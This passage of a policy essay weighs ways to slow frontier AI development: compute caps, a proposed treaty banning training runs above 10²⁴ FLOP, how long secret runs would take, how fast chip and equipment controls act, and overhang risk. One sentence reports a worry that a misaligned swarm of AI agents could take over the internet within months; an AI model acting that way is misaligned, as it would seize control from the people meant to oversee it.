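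However, the group points out that any fixed cut in compute adds most of the extra time too early. It considers time more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. A permanent twofold slowdown has the same problem. Ideally, developers would move quickly through the safer stages and save the delay for the dangerous ones, but someone would have to recognise the dangerous stages in time. The group would prefer a limit on the risk each company may create, enforced by independent assessors, though it admits that companies would pressure the assessors and that governments could abuse the system.

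### Keeping an agreement not to train

A treaty that forbids large training runs needs to prevent them for as long as it is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is about a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1 and one thirty-eighth of that used in Meta's Llama run.

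They want this halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They think the US could gain only about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last a couple of years before someone else did. At 5x annual growth, even a ten-year delay would require a lasting cut in compute of nearly ten million-fold, so a twofold cut is irrelevant to the main aim.

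A slowdown could still help enforce the treaty by giving inspectors more time to discover a secret run. The next table shows how long a run would take to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP if each H100 performed as well as Meta's.

| Chips used in secret | Full speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 58 days |
| 16,384 H100s | 1.8 days | 3.5 days |

The proposal would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a banned run on them would take years even without a slowdown. With 1,000 chips, doubling the run from 29 days to 58 could matter a great deal. If inspectors visited every 40 days, the run could no longer fit between two visits. With a cluster as large as Meta's, the run would take about four days instead of two, which would help only if governments could detect it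 and intervene that quickly. A cluster of that size would also be much harder to hide.

Slower chips also wouldn't stop better algorithms from weakening the treaty's compute limit. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, a training run at the upper limit would match Meta's 2024 run in a little over three years. After ten years, it would be equivalent to using about 60,000 times as much compute with today's algorithms. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, though compliance would be harder to verify than the number of chips. They suggest checking it through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

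The proposal would give up benefits from more capable AI, end the American lead and expose sensitive information to inspectors. Its supporters acknowledge many of these drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues also concede that governments currently lack the political will for it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but argues that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

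### How soon a control takes effect

A delay that starts too late may fail to serve its purpose. In September 2026, Amodei worried that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Anyone who shares that worry needs a measure that takes effect within weeks or months.

Orders to companies can work that quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down with little preparation, and OpenAI's training pause shows that a company can stop at short notice. But orders only work on companies that a government can force to comply.

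Restrictions on chip sales take longer to have an effect because buyers keep the chips they already have. If a developer's compute would normally grow 5x a year, a ban on all new deliveries would leave it with half the compute it would otherwise have had after five months. At a normal growth rate of 2.5x a year, this would take nine months. A frontier run can then take up to six months more, so the ban might not affect released models for about a year. For example, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s, 14 months after the US banned sales of that chip.

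Controls on chipmaking equipment take even longer to work. A factory can keep using the machines it owns, so losing an order for new ones affects its output only after they would have started running. Chips from those machines would have taken months to reach a data centre, and training a model on them would have taken several more. Stockpiles like Huawei's, which held over a year's supply of memory, delay the effect further.

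This makes equipment controls suitable for holding a lead over several years, or for supporting a long treaty, but useless against a danger expected next summer. Amodei has proposed ways to slow American companies, and he also backs three bills to tighten chip controls on China, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Many of the bills' effects would arrive after the period he is most worried about. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically review which technologies they control. Such reviews matter especially for rules that take years to work, because chips and training methods may have changed by then.

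### Does a delay store up a later jump?

One objection to slowing AI is that it might create an "overhang", in which progress accumulates and arrives all at once when the restriction ends. Chips, data and ideas would build up in the meantime, and the first unrestricted training run could use all of them.

Something similar happened before the current boom, though no rule caused it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and a vast amount of text was already digital. Companies could therefore expand very quickly once they saw what language models could do. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022.

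This objection is serious for a near-ban but weak for a twofold slowdown, because the possible jump when the restriction ends is much smaller. If a developer could suddenly use twice as much compute with the same algorithms, its models' time horizon would become 1.37 times as long, by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. If time horizons normally double every four months, that is less than two months of progress. Ending a hundredfold restriction would lengthen the horizon about eightfold, which is a year of progress at the same rate.

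Supporters of a delay can reply that even a large jump mostly returns developers to where they would have been without the restriction, so dangerous capabilities arrive no earlier and researchers have had more time to prepare. This reply is incomplete because a jump deprives researchers of the intermediate models on which they could have tested their methods. Developers might also end up ahead of the old trend if the restriction made them compete harder to restart.

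How much companies accumulate during a delay depends on the type of restriction. If a government limits training but lets companies keep buying chips, their unused training capacity grows every month. The AI Futures Project sees a related problem with its own proposal for a temporary pause, in which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could save training data generated during the pause for later use, and their engineers would continue to make models cheaper to run. Limiting the supply of chips leaves companies less hardware to accumulate, though algorithms can still improve.

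Governments could also remove a restriction gradually. For example, if they let the size of the largest permitted run double every five months, lifting a hundredfold restriction would take almost three years, plus the time needed to make up for any growth that would otherwise have happened in the meantime. It would be hard to keep to that schedule while companies that already owned the chips pressed to use them.
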